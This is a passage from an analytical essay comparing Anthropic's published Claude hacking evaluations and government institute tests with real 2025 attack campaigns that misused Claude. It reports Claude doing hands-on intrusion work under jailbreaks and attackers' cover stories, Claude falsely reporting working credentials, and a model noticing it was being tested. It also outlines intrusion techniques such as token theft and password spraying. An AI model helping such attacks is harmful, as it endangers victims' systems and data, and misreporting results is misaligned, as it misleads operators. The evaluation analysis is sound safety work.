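Anthropic's denial of a catastrophic risk is also compatible with a good deal of ordinary crime. The company described web applications as the largest target for cybercrime at scale, and wrote that a model with only moderate success rates could give attackers meaningful help there because mistakes have few consequences. It specifically mentioned novices who struggle to interpret scanner output. Opus 4 solved every easy web challenge. By Anthropic's reasoning, the model could probably help an unskilled criminal break into badly built websites.

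### What a success in 30 attempts means

Nearly all these scores are pass@30. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. For a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

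| Chance on one attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 50% | 97% | nearly 100% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten therefore gets almost the same score as one that fails half the time. The measure is good for showing whether a model can do something at all, which is what a tester needs to know to rule out a danger, but it shows little about how reliably the model can do it.

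How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can retry. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and the model has a 10% chance of completing each one on a single try. If it can try every step 30 times, it has about an 81% chance of getting through all five. With one try per step, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Real intrusions lie in between. An attacker scanning thousands of VPN gateways, as GTG-2002 did, can fail at most of them and move on to the next. Inside a company's network, failed logins may lock an account or alert the security team, so earlier attempts affect the chances of later ones.

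Anthropic made a similar point about its network challenges. A model that succeeds only after many attempts may not help a novice who needs it to do everything, but it could help an expert by exploring a network and trying out ideas.

If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can make several hundred attempts might well succeed at something the card lists as unsolved. A test with a program that checks the flag also separates true successes from false ones automatically, whereas GTG-1002's operators had to do that checking themselves when Claude reported credentials that didn't work.

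The number of attempts makes older results hard to compare as well. Zhang and colleagues gave the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt at each Cybench challenge, with at most 15 rounds of commands, and it solved 17.5% of them. Allowing three attempts with the same harness didn't improve the score, and other harnesses raised it only to 20%. Anthropic later reported 41% for the upgraded version of that model, on a smaller set and with a different setup. Some of the difference will be due to the better model and some to the more generous test, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

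### Irregular's findings on Claude 4

Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* describes how the models approached the challenges, which the scores don't show. It also compares Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on particular challenges. This makes it better evidence of progress than the totals in the cards, because Anthropic changed the set of challenges between February and May.

One challenge was a website that identified its logged-in users by a number from 0 to 999, stored in a cookie. Anyone who noticed this could try all thousand numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely succeeded. It tended to focus too much on the last file it had read and to try attacks unrelated to the flaw. Sonnet 4 worked through a list of common website weaknesses and sometimes reached the right one. Opus 4 found the flaw by reading the source code, and it changed its approach when an attack ran into trouble.

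Another website let an attacker read private files, but only by making the site insert them into a PDF. The solver had to find the flaw, write a request that exploited it and extract the text from the PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, and Sonnet 4 also succeeded only rarely. Opus 4 succeeded in well over half, and downloaded a program to read the PDF without being told to. Pass@30 would largely obscure Opus 4's reliability, because a model that succeeded on one attempt in ten would almost certainly have earned the same point.

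The example closest to the campaigns, which depended on the same kind of lateral movement, involved a Windows network. Opus 4 controlled one machine, to which an administrator had connected, and had to reach the server that manages the network's accounts. The usual method is to extract the administrator's credentials from the machine's memory with a tool called Mimikatz. Opus 4 instead noticed that the administrator had programs running. It took an access token, which Windows accepts as proof of identity, from one of them and used it to schedule a task that did what it needed.

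Irregular also found that Opus 4 followed an instruction to run many scouting commands at once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the same instruction, usually ran two or three. Opus 4 therefore started with more information about the system and needed fewer turns.

The report lists persistent weaknesses in planning, understanding networks and putting knowledge into practice. In one test, Sonnet 4 tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It diagnosed the error and created the folder, but then abandoned the script and started on something else. In another, it searched a network for a server and skipped every address from 51 to 199 for no apparent reason. Both Claude 4 models often picked the correct tool, such as Mimikatz, but then gave it the wrong settings or misread its output.

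These weaknesses are real, but the evidence for them is uneven. The two failures described in detail are Sonnet 4's, while the detailed successes are Opus 4's, so if the attackers used Opus 4, the published examples give little evidence of where it would have failed them. Irregular also qualified its finding on planning, writing that long-term coherence remained a challenge "without extensive scaffolding", which GTG-1002's harness supplied. An ordinary network scanner also doesn't make mistakes like skipping a range of addresses, and both groups had access to such tools.

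Anthropic introduced the report in July 2025 in more urgent terms than it had used in the system card. It wrote in *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) that models were approaching human-level offensive ability in some scenarios. It also repeated the finding that Opus 4 lost track of long plans when it met unexpected obstacles. The underlying tests were the same, so only the emphasis changed, but the July post would have worried readers more than the May verdict.

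The report and the card give different totals for the number of challenges. Irregular gives 31 of 48 for Opus 4 and 25 of 48 for Sonnet 4, or 65% and 52%. The five types in the card add up to 31 of 58 and 25 of 58, or 53% and 43%. Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, but the changes it logged and the footnotes it added or amended concern other subjects. The hacking scores are the same as in the original May version.

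The solved challenges match exactly, so if Irregular used a smaller set, it must have left out ten challenges that neither model solved. Most of these would probably have been in cryptography, which has the most failures. An error in adding up the total would produce the same figures. The card is the safer source because it breaks its numbers down by type and difficulty. The discrepancy changes the percentages but not what either model solved.

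### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 about six weeks before it detected GTG-1002's campaign, and tested the model much less thoroughly than Opus 4. The RSP required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had it. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky areas showed a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if it had six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. The company still ran some automated tests, but it didn't use expert testers, and outside governments did no new testing.

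Anthropic tested Opus 4.1's hacking ability with only part of its collection and published a single score. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, again with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic called this an incremental improvement. It published no figures for networks or binary exploitation, the areas it considered most informative.

Opus 4's August score is also lower than the dropped challenges can explain. In May it had solved 22 of 39. Even if it had solved all four of the dropped challenges, 18 solves would remain, or 17 if the new set included the one challenge that Anthropic had skipped in May. Opus 4 must therefore have failed at least one challenge in August that it had solved in May. Anthropic did not explain the difference, which could come from a change in the setup or from chance.

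Chance alone could explain Opus 4.1's lead of 18 solves to 16. If a model solves eight of the challenges on only 2% of attempts, then with repeated attempts it will pass each of them in about 45% of test runs. Two identical models would then differ by two or more solves in almost half of all comparisons. The lead is therefore weak evidence either way about whether Opus 4.1 was the better hacker.

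Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 4.1 stayed below the thresholds for ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, "in all evaluated domains". Hacking was one of those domains, although the addendum repeats that the RSP has no formal threshold for it. In practice, Anthropic applied its verdict on Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, assuming that such a similar model could not be much more dangerous. That assumption was reasonable, but if GTG-1002 used Opus 4.1, it used a model whose ability to attack a network Anthropic had never publicly scored.

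### Scores without a pass mark

The lack of a cut-off was particular to hacking. In the same Claude 4 card, Anthropic set a cut-off for each of its main tests of AI research. One test required a model to write a compiler, a program that translates code, that passed 90% of the test cases. Opus 4 passed about 64% of the basic cases and 9% of the advanced ones, so readers can see that it fell short. For the hacking tests, the card gives descriptions, reasons and scores but no cut-off, so nobody outside the company can tell whether solving a third or fourth network challenge would have changed the verdict.

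The February card came close to setting a threshold. Anthropic wrote there that it would run the hard challenges if a model solved medium ones in networks, binary exploitation and at least one other category, or if experts thought the model would greatly strengthen unskilled attackers. In May, Opus 4 met the first condition by solving medium challenges in networks, binary exploitation, web applications and cryptography, but Sonnet 4 did not. Meeting the condition only required Anthropic to run the hard challenges, which it had done, and Opus 4 solved 3 of 14. The May card doesn't mention the condition or that Opus 4 had met it.

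Anthropic made a firmer claim about binary exploitation. In February it wrote that a model would need to solve these challenges consistently, particularly with a solve rate near 100% on the easy and medium ones, before it could meaningfully assist in cyber operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 5 of 13. In May Anthropic dropped the percentage but still called consistent success a likely minimum for such assistance. Opus 4 solved 5 of the 7 easy and medium challenges, and Sonnet 4 solved 3. By the February standard, none of these models should have been able to help an attacker meaningfully.

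This is the most testable statement in the cards, and the campaigns are strong evidence against it. Claude scanned networks, extracted credentials and sorted stolen data for GTG-2002, and did most of the hands-on work for GTG-1002. This holds whichever of the three models an attacker used, because all three fell below the bar. The scores may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat one difficult skill as a requirement for being useful, when attackers with stolen passwords and off-the-shelf tools could often do without it. Irregular later drew a similar distinction in *Introducing SOLVE+*, which presents a scoring system for whole operations and describes finding and exploiting flaws as only one of the abilities an operation needs.

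Anthropic's reluctance to set a numerical pass mark has some merit. With only four network challenges, any pass mark would have been arbitrary, and with 30 attempts at each, luck could have affected the results considerably. Experts who had read the models' attempts could consider details that a total leaves out, such as whether a failure came from a misunderstanding or a typing error. But their judgement is reliable only if its assumptions about how attackers work are sound, and the cards leave many of those assumptions unstated.

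## Reading the government institutes' tests

The US and UK governments have each set up an institute that tests AI models independently of the companies that make them. Their results could serve as an outside check on Anthropic's verdicts. But the institutes have published detailed hacking scores for only one of the main Claude models that attackers could have used in 2025, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is the oldest of them.

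### Which Claude models the institutes tested

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That autumn, UK AISI and its US counterpart (US AISI) both tested the upgraded version and gave Anthropic their findings before it came out. They published a joint technical report in November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two had never before shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model.

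The public knows much less about the later tests. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that both institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that it had drawn on their analysis when choosing the model's safeguards. The Claude 4 card, published in May, has two short paragraphs on the institutes' test of Opus 4, which covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the model's ability to act on its own. Neither card includes a score or a finding from the institutes, and the institutes do not appear to have published their Opus 4 results. Anthropic mentioned no government test of Sonnet 4.

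Opus 4.1 had no new government test. Anthropic wrote that the outside assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant", but those assessments were not available to readers.

UK AISI received an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release. The findings that Anthropic reproduced in the model's system card cover misalignment (behaviour that goes against what developers or users want, such as resisting replacement), not hacking. UK AISI also found that the model's output mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. A model that detects a test might behave differently in it, though Anthropic found no sign of this when it reviewed a sample from its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

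| Model | Government testing before release | Government hacking results in public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | UK | Only as a comparison model in the joint report |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US and UK | Detailed scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US and UK | None in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4 | US and UK | None known |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None mentioned | None known |
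| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK, on misalignment | None known |

### The UK challenges and the skill scale

UK AISI gave the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and UK AISI staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately. Writing challenges privately keeps the answers out of the model's training data and lets testers imitate particular kinds of misuse. The model did slightly worse on the private challenges, but UK AISI thought the comparison too uncertain to show that the model had memorised public answers.

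Expert reviewers graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6. The table shows the scale, with the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Level | Who would have this skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical non-expert | Someone with technical experience but little or no security knowledge, such as a software engineer | 90% of 29 |
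| 2. Cybersecurity apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years of professional security experience | 36% of 14 |
| 3. Cybersecurity practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years of experience | Levels 3 and 4 together: no reported successes, and at least three failures |
| 4. Cybersecurity expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | See level 3 |
| 5. Moderately resourced state | A government hacking operation | No challenges |
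| 6. Well-resourced state | A leading government hacking operation | No challenges |

UK AISI cautioned that the challenges might not resemble the real work of people at each level, so a 36% score at level 2 doesn't mean that the model could do a third of an apprentice's job. The reviewers also rated each skill separately, which means a single challenge could need an apprentice's knowledge of operating systems but only a non-expert's knowledge of networks.

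The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 82% of the non-expert challenges and 29% of the apprentice ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 52% and none. At apprentice level, the upgraded Claude's lead over its predecessor comes down to one challenge, 5 of 14 against 4 of 14. UK AISI measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores (s) divided by the square root of the number of challenges (N):

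standard error = s / √N

The standard error for 5 solves in 14 is about 13 percentage points, while one extra solve raises the score by only 7. A different selection of apprentice challenges could easily have reversed the order of the two models.

The model solved 82% of 17 non-expert challenges in exploiting flaws, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In network operations, it solved 72% of 18 non-expert challenges and none of the 4 harder ones. Planning and carrying out attacks involves combining several skills over many steps. The model solved 69% of the non-expert challenges in planning attacks and 75% of those in carrying them out, but failed all 8 that needed an apprentice's skill or more.

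The two sets of failures came from the tests most like an intrusion, but they are weak evidence of a limit on capability. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, compared with about 10% after Anthropic's 30 failures. UK AISI also wrote that it had not designed the tests to measure attack planning and execution thoroughly, and it drew no strong conclusions about either.

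### Testing the model with human help

In automated tests, the model works alone, but an attacker can step in when it gets stuck. UK AISI therefore took three challenges of at least apprentice difficulty and looked for the least human help that would let the model solve them.

Testers could help the model in two ways. They could put hints in the prompt, such as a full description of a flaw, to find out whether the model could exploit one it had failed to find. They could also supervise the model as it worked, approving each step, editing it, asking for another or giving advice. If the model went off track, a tester could correct it and see whether it could finish the rest.

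The model failed all three challenges even with help:

- One challenge required three flaws to gain control of a system. The model consistently found two of them, but no amount of hinting got it close to exploiting the third, a cryptographic weakness.
- Another required the model to log in as an administrator by tampering with a website's cookies. It sometimes suggested the right weakness. The testers then gave it the correct method and a partly written program, and it still could not produce a working exploit.
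- The third involved DNS cache poisoning, which means planting false entries in the records that computers use to find websites, so that visitors end up at an address the attacker has chosen. The model found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan. It could not carry out the plan, even with a tester guiding it.

In the two challenges the testers described most fully, the model knew roughly what to do but failed at the technical execution. This is evidence against the idea that a little human help would have made this model a capable hacker. But three challenges is a small sample, and the testers helped only where the model had already failed. They did not measure how much time the model would have saved a skilled person who did the hard step and left the rest to it. GTG-1002's operators worked more like that, with a newer model.

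### The US test on Cybench

US AISI ran the same model on all 40 Cybench challenges, ten times each, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 13 challenges at least once, or 32.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the comparison models, solved 14, or 35%. US AISI found that the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

The US results also show how reliable the model was, which Anthropic's pass@30 scores mostly don't show. Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 challenges, 8 of them on all ten attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5%, not far below the 32.5% it reached with ten. It could usually either do a task dependably or not do it at all, so an attacker would have gained little by retrying. It succeeded on 2 of 10 attempts at the hardest challenge it solved, which had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes.

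The test also provides a fairer measure of how much the setup matters than the comparisons available from Anthropic. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges in Zhang and colleagues' 15-round test but averaged 25.3% on a single attempt in US AISI's. Most of the gain probably came from US AISI's better tools, its repairs to faulty challenges and its higher message limit. When US AISI counted only solutions reached within 15 messages, every model's score fell significantly, but cutting the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the upgraded Claude's score by less than one percentage point. Allowing more than 100 messages would therefore have added little by itself, though a better harness might have added more.

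The upgraded model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) in the US institute's test and 14 of 34 (41%) in Anthropic's. If the six challenges Anthropic left out were mostly ones the model couldn't solve, the two results are nearly the same. The similar counts are the best public evidence that Anthropic's scores on individual hacking challenges were sound, though they cover only an older model and a public set of challenges.

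### What the institutes left out

UK AISI listed nine skills that matter for attacks and tested six. It left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing and using malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. It suggested that automated challenges might test some of these poorly, because an attacker would go back and forth with a model many times while working on malware or a fraudulent message. Expert testers working with the model, or studies comparing people with and without it, might reveal more.

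US AISI's longer list of work that future tests could cover included researching a target organisation from public sources, writing exploits for known flaws, modifying malware, moving through a network that uses common business software, keeping access and avoiding detection. Most of this also appears in Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 campaigns. The institutes had identified many of the relevant gaps in their tests about ten months before GTG-1002's attacks, but a list of untested skills doesn't show whether the model had them.

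The two institutes also tested only one basic harness design, so their scores are best read as a minimum. UK AISI found faults in its own tools, and the scores rose when it fixed them, so it thought further improvements were possible. Its prompts deliberately gave the model very little information. One example gave only the web address where the flag was hidden and asked the model to find it. GTG-2002, by contrast, gave Claude Code a file of techniques for each stage of an attack. The institutes expected that users with more time would get better performance from the model, and wrote that a larger budget might also help, since their tests had cost far less than paying a person to do the work.

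### Whether the model would refuse

Both institutes also tried jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. US AISI used harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and other illegal activities. Another version of the model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half got a 4 or a 5.

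UK AISI tested the model as an agent, giving it simulated tools and harmful tasks in areas including fraud, terrorism and cybercrime. A simple template raised the share of tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. The simulated tools made the tasks easier than real ones, so this result measures how often the model complied and doesn't show that it could have completed a real attack. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

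This finding anticipated the campaigns more clearly than any other in the joint report. US AISI suggested that future tests should study attackers who conceal their intentions, as GTG-2002 later did with its cover story. But the finding applies to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic changed the safeguards on later models.

### Scores without a safety verdict

The institutes published no overall judgement of the model's safety. They opened the report with a warning not to treat the results as showing whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and wrote that they had not collected the information needed to work out how large or likely a risk was. UK AISI's conclusion about safeguards came closest to a verdict, but both institutes added that it could not be used to determine how risky the system was as a whole.

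The campaigns can't prove the institutes wrong in the way they can count against Anthropic's statements, because a break-in with Claude's help would not contradict a report that the model solved 36% of 14 apprentice challenges. US AISI also wrote that observing how attackers misuse models would provide better evidence of the models' real effects than tests before release.

Neither GTG-2002 nor GTG-1002 is likely to have used the model that the published scores come from. A reader in mid-2025 could have assumed that newer Claude models were at least as capable, and expected them to do simple hacking tasks reliably. But the scores gave no reason to expect a model to do most of the hands-on work of an intrusion, because the tested model had failed every multi-step challenge above non-expert level.

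Two other attackers, GTG-5004 and the group behind the Vietnam campaign, may have used the model, and the gaps in UK AISI's test matter most in these two cases. GTG-5004 sold ransomware, and UK AISI had not tested the model's ability to write malicious code. The Vietnam campaign targeted critical infrastructure, which the test also left out.

Later government results are harder to connect to Claude. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools tests of more than 30 models from several developers. The newest of these models were released in October 2025, so the report came too late to warn of the two main campaigns. It reports that the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023, and that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. These success rates aren't directly comparable with the 36% from 2024, because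 they are averages across attempts, while the earlier test counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

UK AISI also spent two weeks improving one leading model's harness, which raised the model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Even so, the models it tested rarely got past the first stage of a simulated network attack. UK AISI did not name the models because it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4 was among the better performers. In 2026, it did publish results for Claude Mythos Preview by name.

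## Matching the skills tested with the skills the attackers used

The campaigns depended partly on skills that Anthropic's tests left out. The tests covered breaking into websites and moving through networks, and Claude did both in the campaigns. But the tests covered little of what an attacker does with stolen data, and they didn't measure how many victims one attacker could handle at once.

The table compares the two main campaigns with the tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Each fraction is the share of challenges the model solved at least once in 30 attempts. Opus 4.1 is missing because Anthropic published only a Cybench score for it.

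| Stage | What the campaigns needed | Closest test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Scan thousands of VPN gateways, list a target's services | Network challenges | 2/4 | 1/4 | Partly, on a few machines |
| Getting in through a flaw | Find and exploit a weakness in an exposed system | Web applications | 12/15 | 11/15 | Yes |
| Getting in with passwords | Try stolen or common passwords on many accounts | Network challenges | No separate score | No separate score | Not at volume |
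| Moving through the network | Extract credentials, find out what they open | Network challenges and cyber ranges | 2/4; no figures for the ranges | 1/4; ranges not run | Yes, but with few tests |
| Hiding | Disguise malware from antivirus software | Reverse engineering, a different skill | 4/8 | 3/8 | No |
| Keeping access | Create a hidden account | None | None | None | No separate test |
| Using the data | Sort thousands of records by value | None | None | None | No |
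| Extortion | Set a ransom, write the note | None | None | None | No |
| Handling many victims | Attack several organisations at once and keep separate records | None | None | None | No |

### Where the tests and the campaigns overlapped

The closest match is in exploiting web flaws. In the GTG-1002 example where Claude wrote and tested an exploit for an operator to approve, Anthropic identified the flaw as a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider send requests through a server that can often reach internal systems the outsider can't. Claude confirmed that the exploit worked by getting the target to contact a machine the group controlled. Web CTF challenges require much the same work. Opus 4 had solved all 11 easy web challenges and Sonnet 4 had solved 10, so this ability was foreseeable from their scores.

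The tests match the attacks less closely on scouting. A network challenge has a handful of machines, while GTG-2002 scanned thousands of gateways. The extra addresses don't make scanning much harder, because an ordinary scanner can work through them, but they do make the results harder to interpret. GTG-1002 had Claude list hundreds of services and pick out those worth attacking, whereas a small challenge has far fewer services to rule out.

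Inside the networks, Claude took certificates from configuration files, tried stolen credentials on databases and logging systems, and recorded what each credential gave it access to. Anthropic tested this kind of work with only four network challenges, and Opus 4 solved two. If those four were a random sample of all such challenges, that score would be compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, a range too wide to show much about Opus 4's skill at this stage.

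### What the tests left out

CTFs generally end soon after the break-in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the steps that six recent models took on 240 challenges into the phases of a professional security test. Less than 2% of the steps came after exploitation, and most of those consisted of reading the flag. The attackers in the 2025 campaigns still had much of their work to do after breaking in.

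Some of the gaps matter more than others. Claude could clearly read a company's accounts and write a threatening letter, so Anthropic would have learned little about the model's ability by testing it on ransom notes, even though the notes saved the criminal work.

Sorting stolen data is a more serious omission. GTG-2002 had to judge which financial, medical and personal records a victim would pay to keep private, and CTF challenges don't test that judgment because each has a single correct answer. The need was foreseeable, since Rodriguez and colleagues had already listed searching large data stores for sensitive documents among the real misuses of AI they had seen by March 2025. Anthropic listed forensics, the analysis of logs and files, as a test category in the Claude 4 card but gave no separate score for it.

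Hiding malware also had no separate test. Claude disguised Chisel, a public tool that carries traffic through a network, for GTG-2002, and also wrote a replacement that used none of Chisel's code. The closest category in the card was reverse engineering, which means analyzing how existing programs work. A model could be poor at that and still good at disguising programs.

Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding discovery and attribution and 30% at writing malware, but only about 6% at exploiting flaws. The number of challenges was small and the results can't be applied to Claude, but they show that a model can score low on exploitation and still be better at other skills. The challenges came from Anthropic's partner Pattern Labs, so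 tests of evasion existed at least two months before the Claude 4 release.

The instruction file in GTG-2002's campaign told Claude to try common passwords across many accounts whenever it had found a list of users. Each attempt is trivial, but it is hard to keep track of thousands of results, avoid account lockouts and report accurately what worked. A test with thousands of attempts could have shown how often Claude made the kind of false report that GTG-1002's operators had to check for.

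The most important gap is the number of victims. The notes Claude kept on each of GTG-1002's targets let work resume days later or pass to another operator. Adding instances of Claude takes accounts, money and a harness, not a more capable model, so a tester could rate the model's skill correctly and still badly underestimate the size of the campaign. This fits Anthropic's reaction in its summary of the case, where it wrote that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how quickly they had developed "at scale".

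### Why ordinary tools were enough

In the Claude 4 card, 39 of the 58 challenges tested cryptography, binary exploitation or reverse engineering, skills that the attackers appear to have used little. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes Claude breaking an encryption scheme or taking over a program through a memory error.

Both groups cracked passwords, and GTG-2002's file listed attacks on Kerberos, the system that checks identities on Windows networks. These attacks involve cryptography, but public tools already do the mathematics. GTG-1002 also had programs for analysing compiled software, so it may have done some reverse engineering that Anthropic didn't describe.

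GTG-1002 could rely on public tools because specialists had already built the techniques into them. A password cracker includes the method of attack, and a database exploitation tool includes the commands that extract records from a badly built website. Someone still has to choose the tool, configure it, read the output and decide what to do next. Claude took over most of this work, which used to fill an experienced person's day.

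CTFs test tool use only indirectly. Anthropic gave its models standard security programs, but a model earned points only for finding the flag, not for running a scanner correctly. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether a model can write a correct command for a particular security tool, and reports that early hacking benchmarks did not check this directly. Irregular's observation that the Claude 4 models often chose the right tool but gave it the wrong settings was therefore more relevant to the campaigns than many of the scores.

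The models' success rates depend considerably on which challenges are counted. Opus 4 solved 14 of the 19 web and network challenges (74%) and 17 of the other 39 (44%). Sonnet 4 solved 12 of 19 (63%) and 13 of 39 (33%). The gap is partly because most of the web challenges were easy, but it remains when only easy challenges are compared: Opus 4 solved 12 of 12 in web and networks and 11 of 17 in the other categories. Combining all the challenges gives Opus 4 a rate of 53%, which understates its performance in the areas that mattered most to these attackers. Anthropic avoided this by reporting each category separately.

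But ordinary tools were enough only for some targets. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations and got into about four. Anthropic hasn't explained why the other attempts failed. If those organisations had patched every known flaw, the group would have had to find new ones, which takes the skills that the hard puzzles test. So although the puzzles were a poor guide to the damage the campaign did, they may have tested the skills whose absence kept it from doing more.

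### Simple attacks and catastrophic risk

On the day Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign, the forum user baybar argued in *baybar's shortform* that the company's system cards understated what its models could do. As evidence, baybar cited the card for Sonnet 4.5, a model released after the attacks. In that card, Anthropic reported that expert testers thought the model could not carry out "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

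A commenter in baybar's thread accepted that Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't carry out advanced operations, but argued that this offers little safety if simple ones work. The commenter reasoned that open-source security tools are not hard to learn and many organisations are vulnerable to the easiest attacks, and thought that fake emails from the head of IT asking staff for their shared passwords might work even better than competent scanning.

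The argument depends on how many worthwhile targets a simple attack can reach. A later campaign suggests there are many. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, or small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls. The attacker found login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, with help from at least two commercial AI services that Amazon didn't name.

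The same case also shows the limits of this argument. The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods, because the victims had patched their software or closed the necessary connections. The attacker noted that one victim's main systems were well protected. The attacker's inability to carry out advanced operations protected organisations with good security but did little for those with weak passwords.

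Another commenter in the thread agreed that the card understated Sonnet 4.5's abilities, but doubted that the RSP was concerned with attacks like GTG-1002's. Version 2.2 referred to "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as those that chain together zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). The commenter took this to mean attacks more sophisticated than GTG-1002's, but also called the wording very vague. Someone could use that reading to defend the verdict, arguing that Anthropic built its tests to detect catastrophic risk and that it is unfair to criticise them for missing ordinary crime.

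*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives this defence some support. It calls CTFs and similar exercises invaluable for judging whether a model can devise new or expert-level attacks. Difficult puzzles make sense for that purpose, because an attack nobody has prepared for could do far more damage than one using known tools.

The defence works for the verdict, which concerned only catastrophe. But Anthropic used the web, cryptography and binary challenges, 46 of the 58, partly to gauge lesser risks such as ransomware. For that purpose, the tests left out important parts of the work that ordinary crime involves.

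### Choosing targets as a form of repeated attempts

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation falls can gain as much from having many targets as from retrying one. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of breaking into any one target, and the results are independent. With 30 targets, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)³⁰ = 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

This calculation is the pass@k formula with targets in place of attempts. On average the group would get into three of the 30. GTG-1002's result of about four is close, though it reflects the operators and the harness as well as Claude. A criminal who will extort anyone has a 96% chance of getting into at least one target, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files still has a 10% chance.

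Some attackers do move from target to target. In one of Anthropic's simulated summaries of GTG-2002's sessions, the criminal's instructions include moving on to the next victim once finished. A separate summary lists several companies as "abandoned targets". The attacker described by AWS also left well-defended networks for easier ones. Because these attackers can try many targets, an unreliable model is much more useful to them than its success rate on a single target suggests.

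The 96% depends on independence, which fails in several ways:

- Targets may share a weakness. AWS found clusters of compromised firewalls that seemed to belong to the same organisation or to a company managing them for clients. If all 30 targets have the same equipment and settings, they may all fall or all hold, and the chance of any success drops back to 10%.
- The method itself may be wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the model's approach works at all, and that if it does, it succeeds against 20% of targets. The average is still 10% per target, but the chance of at least one success in 30 is only about 50%.
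- One detection can end every attempt. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, which cut off attacks on all the group's targets. A victim who shares warning signs with other organisations can have a similar effect.

Attackers benefit when some targets are weaker than others. If the results are independent and the average chance of success per target is still 10%, having a few very weak targets among many strong ones raises the chance of at least one success above 96%. Scouting helps the attacker find the weak ones first.

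*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how these would change as AI scored higher on Cybench and another benchmark. Across nine kinds of attack, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the chance of success. The researchers advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the breakdown is useful because a CTF score is evidence mainly about the chance of success, while the campaigns were notable largely for the number of attempts.

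### Whether CTF scores predict real intrusions

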